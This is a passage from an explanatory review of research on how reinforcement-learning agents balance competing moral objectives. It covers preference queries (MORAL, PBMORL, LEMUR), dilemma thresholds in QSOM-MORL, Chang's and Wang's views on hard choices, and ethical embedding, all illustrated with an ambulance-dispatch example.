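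The extra answer makes learning harder. Drago and colleagues prove that, with two or more objectives, any model that handles the four answers sensibly loses convexity, the property that guarantees a search for the best fit will not get stuck at a worse one. The extra answer also gives less practical guidance. If the council calls A and C incomparable, the system learns that lives and cover are separate concerns but gets no closer to identifying which policy to run.

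### Choosing what to ask, and when

Hayes and colleagues trace the systematic version of the loop to interactive Thompson sampling, a 2017 algorithm. It addresses the simplest learning problem, the multi-armed bandit, in which the agent repeatedly chooses among fixed options with unknown average results. The algorithm learns about the options and the user's weights at the same time, and chooses its queries based on how uncertain it is about the weights. In simulations it did nearly as well as an ordinary algorithm that was given the user's weights from the start.

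That algorithm assumed weighted sums, so it could not have represented a council that judges by the lower score. Roijers, Zintgraf and colleagues (2020) removed this restriction by modelling the user's utility function with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that fits a flexible curve to a few observations and estimates how uncertain the curve is at each point. The number of queries also grew much more slowly than the number of trials. The timing of queries matters too, because an agent that asks early may ask about options it only partly knows, while one that asks late has little time to act on the answer. Reymond, Bargiacchi and colleagues (2024) gave a bandit agent separate budgets for trials and queries and let it plan when to use each. It found the best option more often than agents that asked at fixed intervals.

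Peschl and colleagues pick the pair of behaviours whose comparison should eliminate the most possibilities, whichever way the person answers:

$$\max_{(X, Y)} \; \min \Big( \mathbb{E}_w\big[1 - P(X \succ Y \mid w)\big],\; \mathbb{E}_w\big[1 - P(Y \succ X \mid w)\big] \Big)$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_w$ is the average over the system's current beliefs about the weights. If the system considers weights of 0.2 and 0.8 equally likely, comparing A with C scores 0.5, the highest possible value, and comparing A with B scores 0.45. Comparing B with D scores only 0.27, because B wins at any weight and the answer would reveal nothing about the council. The rule's weakness is that comparing a policy with itself also scores 0.5, because the formula measures how unpredictable the answer is, and that answer would be random.

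### Learning from demonstrations and 25 answers

MORAL (Multi-Objective Reinforced Active Learning) was built for cases where nobody can write down a reward for a moral norm. It uses inverse reinforcement learning to infer a reward function that would explain each demonstrator's recorded behaviour. These learned rewards become the objectives, sometimes alongside one that an engineer wrote by hand. The loop of training and comparing then finds the weights for these objectives.

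Peschl and colleagues tested it in two small simulated worlds. In one, Emergency, an agent and six lost people start at random positions on a 36-square grid. The agent has 75 steps to lead people to safety or use a fire extinguisher in one corner. The hand-written reward covers only the time spent at the extinguisher, and the system learns the norm of helping people from 50 demonstrations by another trained agent. The researchers used a rule to answer the queries. It picked whichever recording saved more people or, if the numbers were equal, the one with more time at the extinguisher. After about 10 queries, the agent had learned a reasonable trade-off, consistently saving everyone but spending less time on the fire than it could have. After 25, its behavior closely matched the rule.

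Peschl and colleagues compared MORAL with a well-known method that learns a single reward directly from comparisons. After 1,000 queries, the single-reward method saved almost as many people on average (5.6, against 5.8 for MORAL) but scored 12 on firefighting, against 40. They suspect that it stopped accounting for the fire while learning to rescue people. The comparison was uneven because MORAL also had the demonstrations and the hand-written reward, which the single-reward method's extra queries were meant to offset.

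The Delivery world is larger, and its norms conflict. The agent has 50 steps on a grid of 256 squares, with 12 parcels to deliver, 12 people to help, 12 dirty tiles to clean and 8 vases that break if it steps on them. One simulated demonstrator helped people and another cleaned, and both avoided the vases. The rule that answered the queries chose the recording closest to a target ratio, such as three deliveries for every person helped and every tile cleaned. With 25 queries per run, the final policies matched most of the target ratios closely.

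In another Delivery experiment, a hostile answerer always preferred the recording in which more vases broke. The agent still broke fewer vases as training went on, because both learned rewards penalised breaking them and no positive weights could reverse that. Peschl and colleagues present this as protection against malicious answers, but add that it holds only if all the learned rewards lead to safe behaviour. The same constraint means that the choice of demonstrators limits what anyone can decide later. If every demonstrator neglected the outlying districts, the council's honest answers could not make the agent serve those districts well.

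Fifty queries with randomly chosen pairs gave worse results than 25 with carefully chosen pairs. The error rose sharply when the researchers replaced a tenth of the answers with random ones, a crude imitation of how people contradict themselves. MORAL also relies on a single person to answer the queries, however many demonstrators it learns from.

### PBMORL and the search for a shortlist

PBMORL, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, trains a group of policies instead of one. In Li and Guo's version, the agent first trains briefly on evenly spaced weights without asking anybody. The system then shows the decision-maker two of the resulting policies, chosen for how much the comparison should reveal, and updates a Gaussian-process model of the person's preferences. Each policy's score is its predicted appeal plus a bonus for uncertainty, so a policy can still score well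 when the model has little information about it.

In the next round, the system keeps the highest-scoring policies and their weights, and moves other weights towards them. Suppose the ambulance service has policies trained with weights of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 on lives, and the council's answers favour 0.25. If each weight moves halfway, the new ones are 0.125, 0.25, 0.375, 0.5 and 0.625. Training now concentrates on policies that stress cover, but still includes a few others in case the early answers were misleading. Li and Guo found in preliminary experiments that a search guided only by the best policies tended to get stuck.

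Li and Guo allowed 40 interactions with the decision-maker in each run. Seven of the eight test problems used simulated robots, with objectives such as speed, energy use and jumping height. The eighth was the design of a system of three microgrids, which are small local electricity networks. Its objectives were the benefit to the main grid, the benefit to the microgrids and the amount of stored energy. They compared the method with seven others, four of which, including MORAL, also use preferences.

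The best policy that PBMORL found was often no better than the best from conventional methods. On one of the walking robot's objectives, PBMORL's best policy and a leading rival's were both 7.50 from the ideal. PBMORL improved the average policy on the list more. In the microgrid problem, when the simulated decision-maker favoured the microgrids' own benefit, PBMORL's policies were on average 0.51 from the ideal, compared with 5.05 for an algorithm designed for that problem. The method therefore helps the decision-maker mainly by producing a shorter and more relevant list.

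The experiment is seriously limited because the simulated decision-maker always favoured one objective over all the others. A person with that preference could have stated it beforehand and would not need an interactive method. Li and Guo showed that the system can discover a one-sided preference, which is easier than finding the compromise that a council balancing lives against cover would want.

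The conference version tests the method against eight algorithms and adds a simulated four-legged robot. The aim was to find a gait that people would prefer, such as running like a dog, and the method found a more natural and energy-efficient way of running than the competing algorithms did. This is a better case for asking people during training, since they can recognise a natural gait far more easily than they can define one in advance.

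### Learning the objectives from several people

MORAL and PBMORL need either demonstrations or ready-made rewards for each objective. *LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026) is designed to need neither. It learns the objectives themselves from comparisons made by several people, called teachers. Each teacher answers separate queries, and the system builds a separate reward model from each teacher's answers. The agent trains several policies at once, each giving the teachers a different balance of influence. Whenever new answers change a reward model, the system recalculates the rewards for all the agent's past experience, so that the agent does not keep learning from outdated judgements.

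The earlier method in *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also learns several rewards from comparisons, but it pools the answers as if they came from one teacher. It also asks the teacher to judge each pair under stated weights. This is easy for a program but strange for a person, who has to answer for someone with slightly different priorities. LEMUR borrows this technique, although Adikari and colleagues report that a simpler version without it still learns useful compromises.

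In their main tests, they used computer programs as teachers for a moon lander, two running or hopping robots and a robot arm that closes a drawer. One teacher might be written to prefer speed and the other low effort. LEMUR came closer than five alternatives to the performance of an agent with access to the teachers' true preferences. Two of the alternatives merged the conflicting teachers into one reward and made little progress. MORAL improved at first on the hopping robot and then declined, which Adikari and colleagues attribute to its rewards staying fixed after the demonstrations. Compared with the 2025 method, LEMUR was clearly ahead on one task out of four and about level on the rest, by a standard measure of how good and how varied a set of policies is.

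The default budget was 3,900 queries per teacher, but 260 were enough for adequate policies. In a further test, the researchers themselves acted as the two teachers, one preferring fast running and the other calm movement. Each compared 200 pairs of short videos in under 30 minutes. At that speed, 3,900 queries would take almost ten hours. The agent learned a policy that balanced the two preferences.

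LEMUR asks people about the objectives while the agent learns but settles the trade-off a posteriori, when each stakeholder selects the policy that suits them best from the set it has produced. This works well where everybody can have their own policy, as with the settings of a household robot. Adikari and colleagues also measure success this way, counting the best policy in the set for each teacher. An ambulance service, however, cannot run one policy for the emergency physician and another for the residents of the outskirts. If they were the teachers, LEMUR could show them the available compromises, but they would still have to agree on one.

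### Who answered the questions

Most of the evidence for asking during training comes from simulated people. The usual reason, given in *ParetoChat* (2026), is that tests with human subjects are expensive and hard to reproduce. That paper presents a conversational tool for optimisation and uses an AI agent as the decision-maker in its experiments. Other researchers have asked live participants to compare robot movements. *CRED* (2026) recruited 25 people on a university campus, and *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) used a robot that had to carry a mug of coffee upright while staying away from a laptop and a person.

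| Test | Who answered | Objectives | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peschl and colleagues, Emergency | A rule | Saving people, fighting a fire | 25 |
| Peschl and colleagues, Delivery | A rule | Delivering, helping people, cleaning | 25 |
| Li and Guo | A simulated person with one favourite objective | Robot movement, electricity supply | 40 |
| Adikari and colleagues, main tests | Scripted teachers | Robot movement, landing a spacecraft | 3,900 per teacher |
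| Adikari and colleagues, human test | The researchers | Fast or calm running | 200 per teacher |
| *CRED* | 25 participants | Robot movement | 6 per task |
| *Asking Smarter Questions* | Live participants | Safe handling of a mug | 10 per task |

Only the two gridworlds have clearly moral objectives, and in both, a rule answered every query. The figure of 25 queries therefore measures how much information the algorithm needs from a perfectly consistent answerer, and is weak evidence of how many questions a councillor would have to answer.

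Besides costing less, simulated answers let researchers measure how closely the agent matched the true preference, because they know what it is. *Asking Smarter Questions* kept this advantage with live participants by showing each person, before the queries, three movements that fitted a reward chosen by the researchers. It then measured how well the robot recovered that reward. The participants were therefore conveying a preference that was not their own. A council choosing between lives and cover has no preset reward to compare against, so researchers would need another test of success, such as whether the councillors still endorse the result after seeing the policies that the agent did not choose.

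## Handing back only the dilemmas

A council that picks a policy from a menu, or answers comparisons during training, states its priorities for the service as a whole. Chaput, Matignon and Guillermin (2023), in *Learning to identify and settle dilemmas through contextual user preferences*, argue that people's priorities depend on the situation. Someone who cannot stand the cold may put comfort before ecology in winter but not in summer. Foreseeing every such situation and stating a preference for each would be daunting. They propose that the agent act alone in easy cases and ask the user only when it meets a dilemma, a situation in which no available action is good enough on every moral objective.

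The QSOM-MORL method extends an earlier learning algorithm called QSOM. The agent keeps a table of expected long-run scores, with one score per objective for each action in each kind of situation. The table lets the agent compare these scores directly, whereas a neural network would encode them in its internal connections.

### Learning which actions to offer

The agent needs options before it can ask anyone to choose, so it starts with a separate training phase. In this phase it runs several searches, called exploration profiles, each guided by its own weights. With four objectives there are five profiles. One gives every objective a weight of 0.25, and each of the others gives 0.9 to a single objective and about 0.033 to each of the remaining three. A profile tries a slightly altered version of a known action and moves towards the altered version if the weighted result improves.

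The small weights on the other objectives keep better actions from being discarded. Suppose an action scores (0.8, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3) and the altered version scores (0.8, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4). If all the weight were on the first objective, the two would tie and the altered version would be discarded, even though it is better. With the small weights, its total is about 0.01 higher, which is enough to keep it.

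The agent also has to try all actions about equally often, because an action it has tried only once may have scored high by luck. In *Identifying and addressing dilemmas with contextualized user preferences*, a chapter of Chaput's thesis, the agent does this by always picking one of the actions it has tried least often in the current situation.

The agent uses the weights only for this search, not to choose actions once it is in service, but they can still limit which actions it finds. The ambulance service would have three profiles, and no weights make B the best option, so the search might not keep an action like B. Chaput's chapter acknowledges that the agent may not discover actions that lie between two profiles' areas of search.

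### The threshold test

Chaput tried the obvious definition of a dilemma, a situation in which the Pareto front contains more than one action, and found that every situation qualified. An action scoring (0.900001, 0, 0, 0) is on the front alongside one scoring (0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9), although hardly any user would hesitate between them. Adding objectives makes the problem worse, since almost any action is slightly ahead on at least one.

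Chaput and colleagues therefore let the user decide what counts as good enough. Raw scores don't work for this because they grow with the length of training. A score of 6 might be close to the maximum after 5,000 steps but mediocre after 10,000. So the agent keeps a second table, updated in the same way but as if every reward had been the highest possible. Dividing the real score by this ideal one gives a ratio between 0 and 1. A score of 6 gives a ratio of 0.86 if the ideal score is 7, and 0.55 if it is 11.

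The user sets an ethical threshold for each objective, which is the lowest ratio they will accept. In a situation $s$, an action $a$ proposed by profile $p$ is acceptable if

$$\exists i\;\; \forall k:\;\; \frac{Q_p(s, a, k)}{Q_p^{\text{th}}(s, a, k)} \ge \zeta_{i,k}$$

Here $Q_p$ is the table of real scores, $Q_p^{\text{th}}$ is the table of ideal ones, $k$ runs over the objectives, and $\zeta_{i,k}$ is the threshold for objective $k$ in the user's $i$-th list. The user can give more than one list, and an action only has to satisfy one of them in full. For example, a user might accept at least 60% on both ecology and well-being, or 80% on ecology with only 50% on well-being. A situation is a dilemma if no action is acceptable:

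$$\text{dilemma}(s, \zeta) \iff \nexists\, (p, a):\; \text{acceptable}(s, p, a, \zeta)$$

Suppose the ambulance agent has to decide where to keep its idle vehicles for the next hour, and can follow any of the four policies in placing them. The ideal score is 40 on each objective. The council has set thresholds of 0.6 for lives and 0.4 for cover.

| Option | Expected scores (lives, cover) | Ratios | Result |
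|---|---|---|---|
| A | 36, 8 | 0.9, 0.2 | Fails on cover |
| B | 20, 20 | 0.5, 0.5 | Fails on lives |
| C | 8, 36 | 0.2, 0.9 | Fails on lives |
| D | 16, 16 | 0.4, 0.4 | Fails on lives |

No option passes, so the agent asks. If the council had set the threshold for lives at 0.5, B would have passed and the agent would have chosen it without asking.

If both thresholds were 0.2, all four options would pass, and the agent would take the one with the highest sum of scores, as Chaput's chapter specifies. It would choose A or C, which each total 44, over B, which totals 40. A council that sets thresholds this low therefore gets a weighted sum with equal weights, the rule that can never select B.

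### One answer for many situations

When the agent meets a dilemma, it removes the dominated options (here D) and near-duplicates, which are actions whose settings all differ by less than 3%. The user then picks one of the remaining options and defines a context, the range of situations in which the same answer should apply. A context sets a lower and an upper limit for every quantity the agent observes. For example, a dispatcher might choose B and apply it between 18:00 and 22:00 whenever three to six vehicles are idle. The agent stores this choice and, if a later dilemma falls within the limits, takes the same action without asking.

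Chaput arrived at this design after two automatic ways of grouping dilemmas failed. The first used the agent's own classification of situations and produced 1,826 groups in 10,000 steps, and more than half of those groups appeared only once. The second, a clustering algorithm, kept creating new groups because successive dilemmas differed so much. Numerical distance is also a poor guide to what matters to a person, who probably wouldn't care about a move from 2:00 to 2:01 but might care about a drop in comfort from 50% to 49%.

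Chaput and colleagues tested the method in a simulated smart grid, a local electricity network in which each agent manages the energy of one building. Each agent observes 11 quantities, such as its battery charge, and controls six, including how much power it draws from the national grid. The four moral objectives were well-being, affordability, equity and environmental sustainability. After training, the agent ran for 10,000 steps with Chaput acting as the user.

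Chaput had to define 42 contexts, most of them in the first 50 steps. The first context covered only the unrealistic starting situation, but the second covered about 400 later dilemmas and the third about 800. The agent had 45 possible actions at each step, nine from each of the five profiles. Removing the dominated actions left 16 on average, and then removing near-duplicates left two to seven, with an average of four.

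The agent did not separate the easy cases from the hard ones in this experiment. According to *Identifying and addressing dilemmas with contextualized user preferences*, all 10,000 steps counted as dilemmas, probably because the thresholds were too high. The agent settled 9,958 of them by reusing stored answers. The experiment therefore shows that a user can cover many situations with few answers, but it did not test whether the agent can handle easy cases alone. It also did not test whether Chaput would have chosen the same action in each of the 800 situations that a single answer covered. A user who sets wider limits will always get fewer questions. Chaput also helped design the system, and Chaput and colleagues say they need studies with several non-expert users.

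A related test suggests why the thresholds could not be met. The researchers ran the trained agents with 20 random sets of weights, and every policy scored around 0.2 for environmental sustainability. A user who asked for half the maximum on that objective would probably have found nothing acceptable at almost every step.

Chaput argues that thresholds are still safer than weights. Wrong weights lead to actions the user does not want, while thresholds set too high only lead to too many questions. Thresholds set too low are more harmful because the agent then settles cases the user would have wanted to see, so Chaput advises setting them high. Users could choose more realistic thresholds if they knew what the agent had learned to achieve, but Chaput warns that this knowledge could tempt them to lower their standards to what the machine can do.

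### Options on a par

QSOM-MORL requests human input when every option falls short of a standard. The philosopher Ruth Chang thinks machines should request it for a different reason, which can apply even when all the options are good. Her 2017 paper *Hard Choices* rejects three common explanations of what makes a choice hard: ignorance, values with no common measure, and options that cannot be compared. She argues instead that the options are on a par, meaning that they can be compared, but neither is better and they are not equally good.

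Chang's point about ignorance matters for any method that shows people a menu of options. In an interview in New Philosopher's *Making hard choices*, posted in October 2026, she imagines choosing between life as a lumberjack and life as a journalist after consulting a god, or an AI, that knew every detail of both lives. "Even a god would find hard choices hard," she says, because the lives are very different. If she is right, a council with a perfect Pareto front, which knew exactly what A and C would achieve, might still find it hard to choose between them.

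In *Human in the Loop!* (2024), Chang separates hard choices from similar cases by asking whether a coin toss would be appropriate. She holds that when people are uncertain about the options, cannot compare them, or face a vague concept, nothing in how the options compare makes it wrong to choose at random. In a hard choice, where the options are on a par, the options themselves never justify a coin toss, though outside reasons such as saving time can. A machine that treats parity as a tie and picks at random is therefore making a mistake.

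In a February 2025 talk, which Cheng reports in *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, Chang argues that people can instead commit or drift. People commit when they put themselves behind some feature of an option, which makes the option more valuable. A council that commits to being a service for the whole city gains a reason to choose C that it did not have when it was only comparing scores. People drift when they choose without standing behind the choice, as the council would if it kept A because A was already running. Chang says she drifted into law, the safe option, and later committed to philosophy.

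A machine might correctly predict that the council would commit to C. On Chang's account, this prediction cannot replace the commitment, because C becomes the better choice only when the council commits to it. If the machine chooses C without that commitment, it acts on a value that nobody has adopted, and over time its values diverge from people's.

In Cherwell's *Ruth Chang* (2026), the interviewer objected that if a machine goes wrong only in hard choices, most of its decisions will still be fine. Chang replied by describing well-meaning parents who choose their child's career, spouse and city. Each choice may be perfectly acceptable, but the child ends up living the parents' version of their life. The example best explains why people should make the hard choices in their own lives. It is less clear how it applies to an ambulance service, where one official's decision is imposed on everyone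 else.

Chang's design for such machines is called the Parity Model. Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model* describes a one-year project that uses simplified "toy" models and is led by Chang with the robotics researcher Nick Hawes. Most AI systems assume that one option must be better than, worse than or equal to another, and the Parity Model adds parity as a fourth possibility. In hiring, the system would rank candidates by set criteria and flag a hard choice to the committee. The committee would clarify which values matter most in that case, and its answer would affect both the appointment and how the algorithm works afterwards. In the February 2026 Cherwell interview, Chang called the ability to recognise hard cases "a necessary fix for alignment" and said that it required fundamentally rewiring current models.

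The evidence for that stronger claim is thin. A one-year project with toy models can show that a program can represent parity, but not that large systems will go wrong without it. The Faculty's description also gives no way for a program to tell that two candidates are on a par rather than equally good. Some philosophers doubt that parity exists. Epistemicists, a minority in this debate, hold that hard choices are hard only because people do not know which option is better. If they are right, a machine with enough information would not need anyone's commitment.

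### Why an optimising agent cannot recognise a hard choice

At the 2026 ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency, Wang agreed with Chang that hard choices exist and that people can resolve them by deliberating. But Wang objected that Chang never says which kind of AI she means, or why machines need to recognise hard choices when people have long accepted ordinary software that does not. Wang tries to answer both questions by looking at how AI agents choose.

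Wang calls two options incommensurable when neither is better and they are not equal. Philosophers traditionally use the small-improvement test to identify such cases. Suppose the council cannot choose between A, which scores (9, 2), and C, which scores (2, 9), and A then improves slightly to (9.2, 2). If A and C had been equally good, the improved A would be better than C. So if the council sees the improvement clearly and still has no preference, A and C were not equal. Wang's category is wider than Chang's parity because it includes minor cases, such as a holiday in Lisbon or Barcelona, where Wang thinks tossing a coin is entirely appropriate.

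An agent that maximises a weighted sum fails this test. With a weight of 0.5 on each objective, A and C both total 5.5, so the agent is indifferent. The improved A totals 5.6, so the agent prefers it to C. The agent would fail with any other weights too, because any two totals are either equal or one is larger. Decision theorists call the underlying assumption Completeness, which means that for every pair of options, either one is better or they are equally good. Incommensurable options violate this assumption by definition.

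Computing the Pareto front does not identify the dilemmas either. One council might value a point on lives exactly as much as a point on cover and be content to toss a coin between A and C, while another might be torn between them. The front is the same for both, because it depends on the scores and not on how anyone compares them. A choice between options on the front can also be easy, as Wang's example of the Holocaust and the piece of cake shows.

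Other possible signals of a hard choice can have other causes. An agent may assign nearly equal probabilities to two actions because it is uncertain, or because they are equally good. Wang accepts that chatbots can describe a choice as hard and give sensible reasons, but argues that they are predicting what a person would say rather than weighing objectives of their own. This objection is weaker than the one to optimisers, because a system that only has to flag hard choices for people could do so by prediction if its predictions were good enough. Wang thinks they would not be in practice, because behavioural data rarely separate incommensurability from indifference or uncertainty.

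The same gap in the data also makes it harder to learn from comparisons. If the council picks C, it may prefer C, it may have picked arbitrarily, or it may have been torn and then convinced itself that it preferred C. The Bradley-Terry model treats all three as evidence of the council's weights. Drago and colleagues' extra answer, "incomparable", would help only if people could reliably tell it apart from "equal" and "not sure". Wang doubts that untrained respondents can do this, and thinks that relying on a few experts would sacrifice democratic legitimacy.

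### When the agent cannot wait for people

Chang proposes that the machine stop and wait for human input. Wang thinks this is not enough in many settings, because people build some agents so that nobody has to make the decisions. A self-driving car may meet many hard choices on one journey, and handing each one to the driver would defeat the car's purpose and create a severe safety hazard. Wang expects the same problem in algorithmic trading, healthcare and military uses. Handing back hard choices suits agents that decide rarely and have time to wait. For other agents, people could choose the rule instead of making each decision, as the policy community did in the liver-allocation study.

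If nobody can answer, the agent can pick at random or try to resolve the choice itself. For Wang, resolving a hard choice means coming to prefer one option through deliberation, which people do by reconsidering their aims. Wang calls agents' inability to do this the Resolution Problem, and distinguishes it from the Identification Problem of recognising hard choices. No known technology lets agents revise their own objectives as people do. Some systems can adjust their reward models, but only within a framework that human designers have set.

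Wang leaves open whether anyone should try to build agents that can rewrite their own objectives. Such agents might adopt harmful objectives, and their decisions would be harder to explain. People may also want to make some value trade-offs themselves. The main argument for building such agents is accountability, because society could hardly hold an AI agent responsible for a hard choice it made at random.

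### A jury of reward models

Wang's proposal for the Identification Problem draws on the philosophers Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz. They suggest that two options are incommensurable when it is permissible to prefer either one, as if a jury inside the person's head were divided. Wang would build this jury into the agent as an ensemble of reward models, each a weighted sum with slightly different weights. The agent acts if the models agree on the best option and treats the choice as hard if they disagree.

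Suppose the ambulance agent has two such models, with weights of 0.4 and 0.6 on lives.

| Option | Total at 0.4 | Total at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| A (9, 2) | 4.8 | 6.2 |
| A, slightly improved (9.2, 2) | 4.88 | 6.32 |
| C (2, 9) | 6.2 | 4.8 |
| A with much better cover (9, 5) | 6.6 | 7.4 |

The models rank A and C differently, so the agent reports a hard choice. They still do after the small improvement to A, so the ensemble passes the test that a single weighted sum fails. If A's cover rose from 2 to 5, both models would rank A above C and the choice would no longer be hard.

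This is a much smaller change than the rewiring Chang calls for, since each model is an ordinary weighted sum. Wang presents it as a concept and has not tested whether it is feasible, but expects it to be slower and more expensive than a single model. It can also still overlook B. If each model submits only its top-ranked option, the council will see only A and C. Comparing the options in pairs would fix this. The first model ranks B above A and the second ranks A above B, so B would also count as a serious candidate.

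### Do user-set thresholds solve the problem?

QSOM-MORL's threshold test detects when no action is good enough, which is neither necessary nor sufficient for a choice to be hard. The system therefore does not clearly refute Wang, although its agent learns by optimising and still stops to ask a person when no action meets the thresholds, even after a small improvement to one option.

Suppose only B and D were available, with thresholds of 0.6 and 0.4. Neither passes, so the agent declares a dilemma, even though B is better than D on both objectives and nobody needs to deliberate. With both thresholds at 0.2, A and C both pass. The council may be torn between them, but the agent does not ask. It adds up the scores and picks A if A's ratio for lives rises from 0.90 to 0.91, which is the behaviour Wang criticises.

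Chaput and colleagues could reply that they were not trying to detect incommensurability. People may reasonably want an agent to consult them whenever it is about to fail one of their minimum standards, whether or not the choice is philosophically hard. A designer could also combine the two tests, so that the agent asks the user when no option meets the minimum standards or when an ensemble disagrees about the options that do.

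Both tests still need someone to set the numbers in advance. The agent consulted the council when the threshold for lives was 0.6, but chose B alone when it was 0.5. In Wang's ensemble, if the two models give lives weights of 0.55 and 0.65, both prefer A to C and the hard choice disappears. A minimum standard is probably easier for a council to debate than a weight, and Chaput's design lets users set it. But even Chaput, who knew the system well, set thresholds that no action met at any step.

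Engineers also retain some influence, because the thresholds apply to ratios that depend on how they define the rewards. If they changed the cover reward so that the worst possible cover earned 0.5 instead of 0, and the best still earned 1, the order of the options would not change, but A's ratio for cover would rise from 0.2 to 0.6. A would then pass thresholds of 0.6 and 0.4, and the agent would stop asking, even though the vehicles and the council's stated standards had not changed.

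Stored answers raise a further difficulty for Chang's view. The dispatcher who chose B for evenings with three to six idle vehicles may have made a real commitment, which the agent then repeats instead of predicting. The Parity Model also allows human input to shape later decisions. But the context may cover hundreds of situations the dispatcher never considered, and at some point repeating the old answer becomes what Chang calls drifting. Chaput's chapter notes that users may want to revise a context after learning something new, which the stored limits and actions make technically simple. However, the agent doesn't prompt them to do so, because it stops asking about any situation a context already covers.

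## Fixing the trade-off in advance, and cases with no time to ask

The dispatcher fixed a small trade-off in advance by storing an answer for busy evenings. Other proposals settle the whole trade-off before the agent starts work, and their supporters have better reasons than convenience.

Suppose two people in the same suburb have cardiac arrests on consecutive nights, with the same ambulances free. If the agent asks whoever is on duty, one dispatcher may send the nearest vehicle while the other holds it back to cover another district. Under a fixed rule, both patients would get the same response. The service can publish the rule, so residents can object before it harms anyone. Engineers can test it on ten thousand simulated nights and count the failures, whereas testing a system that asks dispatchers would mean simulating them too. A rule also works in a fraction of a second, at any hour.

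These advantages have limits. A rule can use only what the agent observes, so it may treat a patient who is alone the same as one with a nurse at the bedside. Fixing the weights sets the agent's goal, but its behavior still depends on what it learns, and a badly chosen weight can make breaking a norm the most rewarding option.

### Giving ethics priority

Designers often add a reward for ethical behaviour to the agent's ordinary reward and adjust its size by hand. In *Guaranteeing the Learning of Ethical Behaviour through Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar replace this manual tuning with a calculation called ethical embedding.

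Their agent has an individual objective, such as reaching a destination quickly, and an ethical objective with two parts. One part penalises breaking a norm and the other rewards praiseworthy actions. An ethical policy gets the best achievable score on both parts, so the agent cannot make up for broken norms with good deeds. The designers want the ethical policy that does best on the individual objective.

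The computer multiplies the ethical score by an ethical weight $w_e$ and adds the result to the individual score. The weight has to be large enough that

$$V_0^{*} + w_e\,(V_N^{*} + V_E^{*}) \;>\; V_0' + w_e\,(V_N' + V_E')$$

Here $V_0$ is the individual score, $V_N$ the score for keeping norms (zero or negative) and $V_E$ the score for praiseworthy actions. The star marks the policy the designers want. The prime marks the runner-up, the next most ethical policy that some weight could select. The algorithm computes the policies that some ethical weight could select, picks out these two and solves for $w_e$. It doesn't need to check the other policies, because any weight that makes the desired policy beat the runner-up also makes it beat them.

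Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues illustrate this with a small game in which rubbish blocks an agent's path. The agent can throw the rubbish at a neighbour, move it without hitting the neighbour, or take it to a bin.

| Policy | Individual score | Ethical score | Ethical weights that select it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throws the rubbish without regard for the neighbour | 4.67 | −5 | Below 0.52 |
| Avoids hitting the neighbour | 1.43 | 1.2 | 0.52 to 0.7 |
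| Takes the rubbish to a bin | 0.59 | 2.4 | Above 0.7 |

The last threshold comes from setting 0.59 + 2.4$w_e$ equal to 1.43 + 1.2$w_e$, which gives $w_e$ = 0.84 / 1.2 = 0.7. With a weight of 0.71, an agent using an ordinary learning algorithm settled on the bin in fewer than 1,500 attempts.

The guarantee is a theorem for finite environments where at least one ethical policy exists. In these environments, some weight makes every optimal policy ethical and as good on the individual objective as any ethical policy can be. This holds because there are only finitely many deterministic policies, and raising the weight makes each unethical one less attractive relative to the ethical ones. Beyond some weight, no unethical policy is optimal.

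The theorem requires that an ethical policy exist, which excludes some of the hardest cases. If the most praiseworthy action requires breaking a norm, no policy is best on both parts, and the theorem does not apply. The theorem also takes the ethical rewards as given, which leaves a lot to the designer. In the ambulance example, suppose the designers treat lives saved as the agent's own objective and cover as the ethical one. C has the most cover, and A is the runner-up because no weight selects B. C scores higher than A when 2 + 9$w_e$ exceeds 9 + 2$w_e$, which happens at any weight above 1. The service then always gets C, which scores seven points lower than A on lives saved. Strict priority suits a shopping robot that must never steal, one of Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues' examples, but both of the ambulance service's objectives are moral.

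Suppose the designers replace the cover score with a norm that penalises every hour in which the worst-served district has no ambulance within reach. Suppose also that B, C and D never break it, while A collects a penalty of 2. The designers now want B, since it saves the most lives of the three policies that comply. Any weight $w_e$ above 2 selects it, because 5 exceeds 9 − 2$w_e$. No weights could select B while cover was a quantity to maximise, so whoever turned cover into a norm and decided how much was enough effectively chose the balanced policy.

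When there is more than one moral value, somebody also has to rank them. *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to several values and tries it on a simulated car that balances safety, comfort and reaching its destination. The car's ethical behaviour changes with how the values are ranked.

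The proofs also get harder to apply as the problem grows, because they assume the agent sees the whole situation and learns a truly optimal policy. *An approximate embedding for designing ethical reinforcement learning environments* (Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, 2025) drops both assumptions. Its method first learns a reference policy that puts the ethical objective strictly first, then searches for the lowest weight that makes other agents behave the same way, since a very large weight can stop agents from learning their own task. The method worked in a simulated multi-agent gathering game that was too large for the original algorithm. But it assumes that a sufficient weight exists, so the evidence for it is experimental rather than a proof.

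### Rules that look good on average

Checking a rule beforehand is useful only if the check uses the right measures. Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026, *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*) trained agents in Craftax, a survival game in which killing harmless creatures is an easy way to get food. An agent with no ethical penalty killed at least one in 95% of its games. They then compared several ways of discouraging this, including weighted sums, a limit on the average number of kills, and a rule that allowed one kill per game and withdrew credit for the score once the agent exceeded that limit.

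The methods were indistinguishable by average score and average kills, but they differed when the researchers counted kills in each game. Among agents with similar average scores, the one trained on a weighted sum killed more than once in 13.8% of games, compared with 1.3% for the one with a limit on average kills and 0.4% for the one with a limit on kills per game. In the worst tenth of its games, the weighted-sum agent averaged 2.2 kills.

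This matters most when designers settle for a compromise. The strictest weights brought kills close to zero, as ethical embedding aims to do, but lowered the score by about 16%. The comparison used a mild weight, which left some violations, clustered in bad games. An ambulance service that set a modest penalty for leaving a district without cover could likewise meet its target over a year while failing the same district repeatedly on a few bad nights. A council that wants to limit those nights should set the limit per night and have engineers report the worst nights as well as the average.

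### Learning the rule from the public

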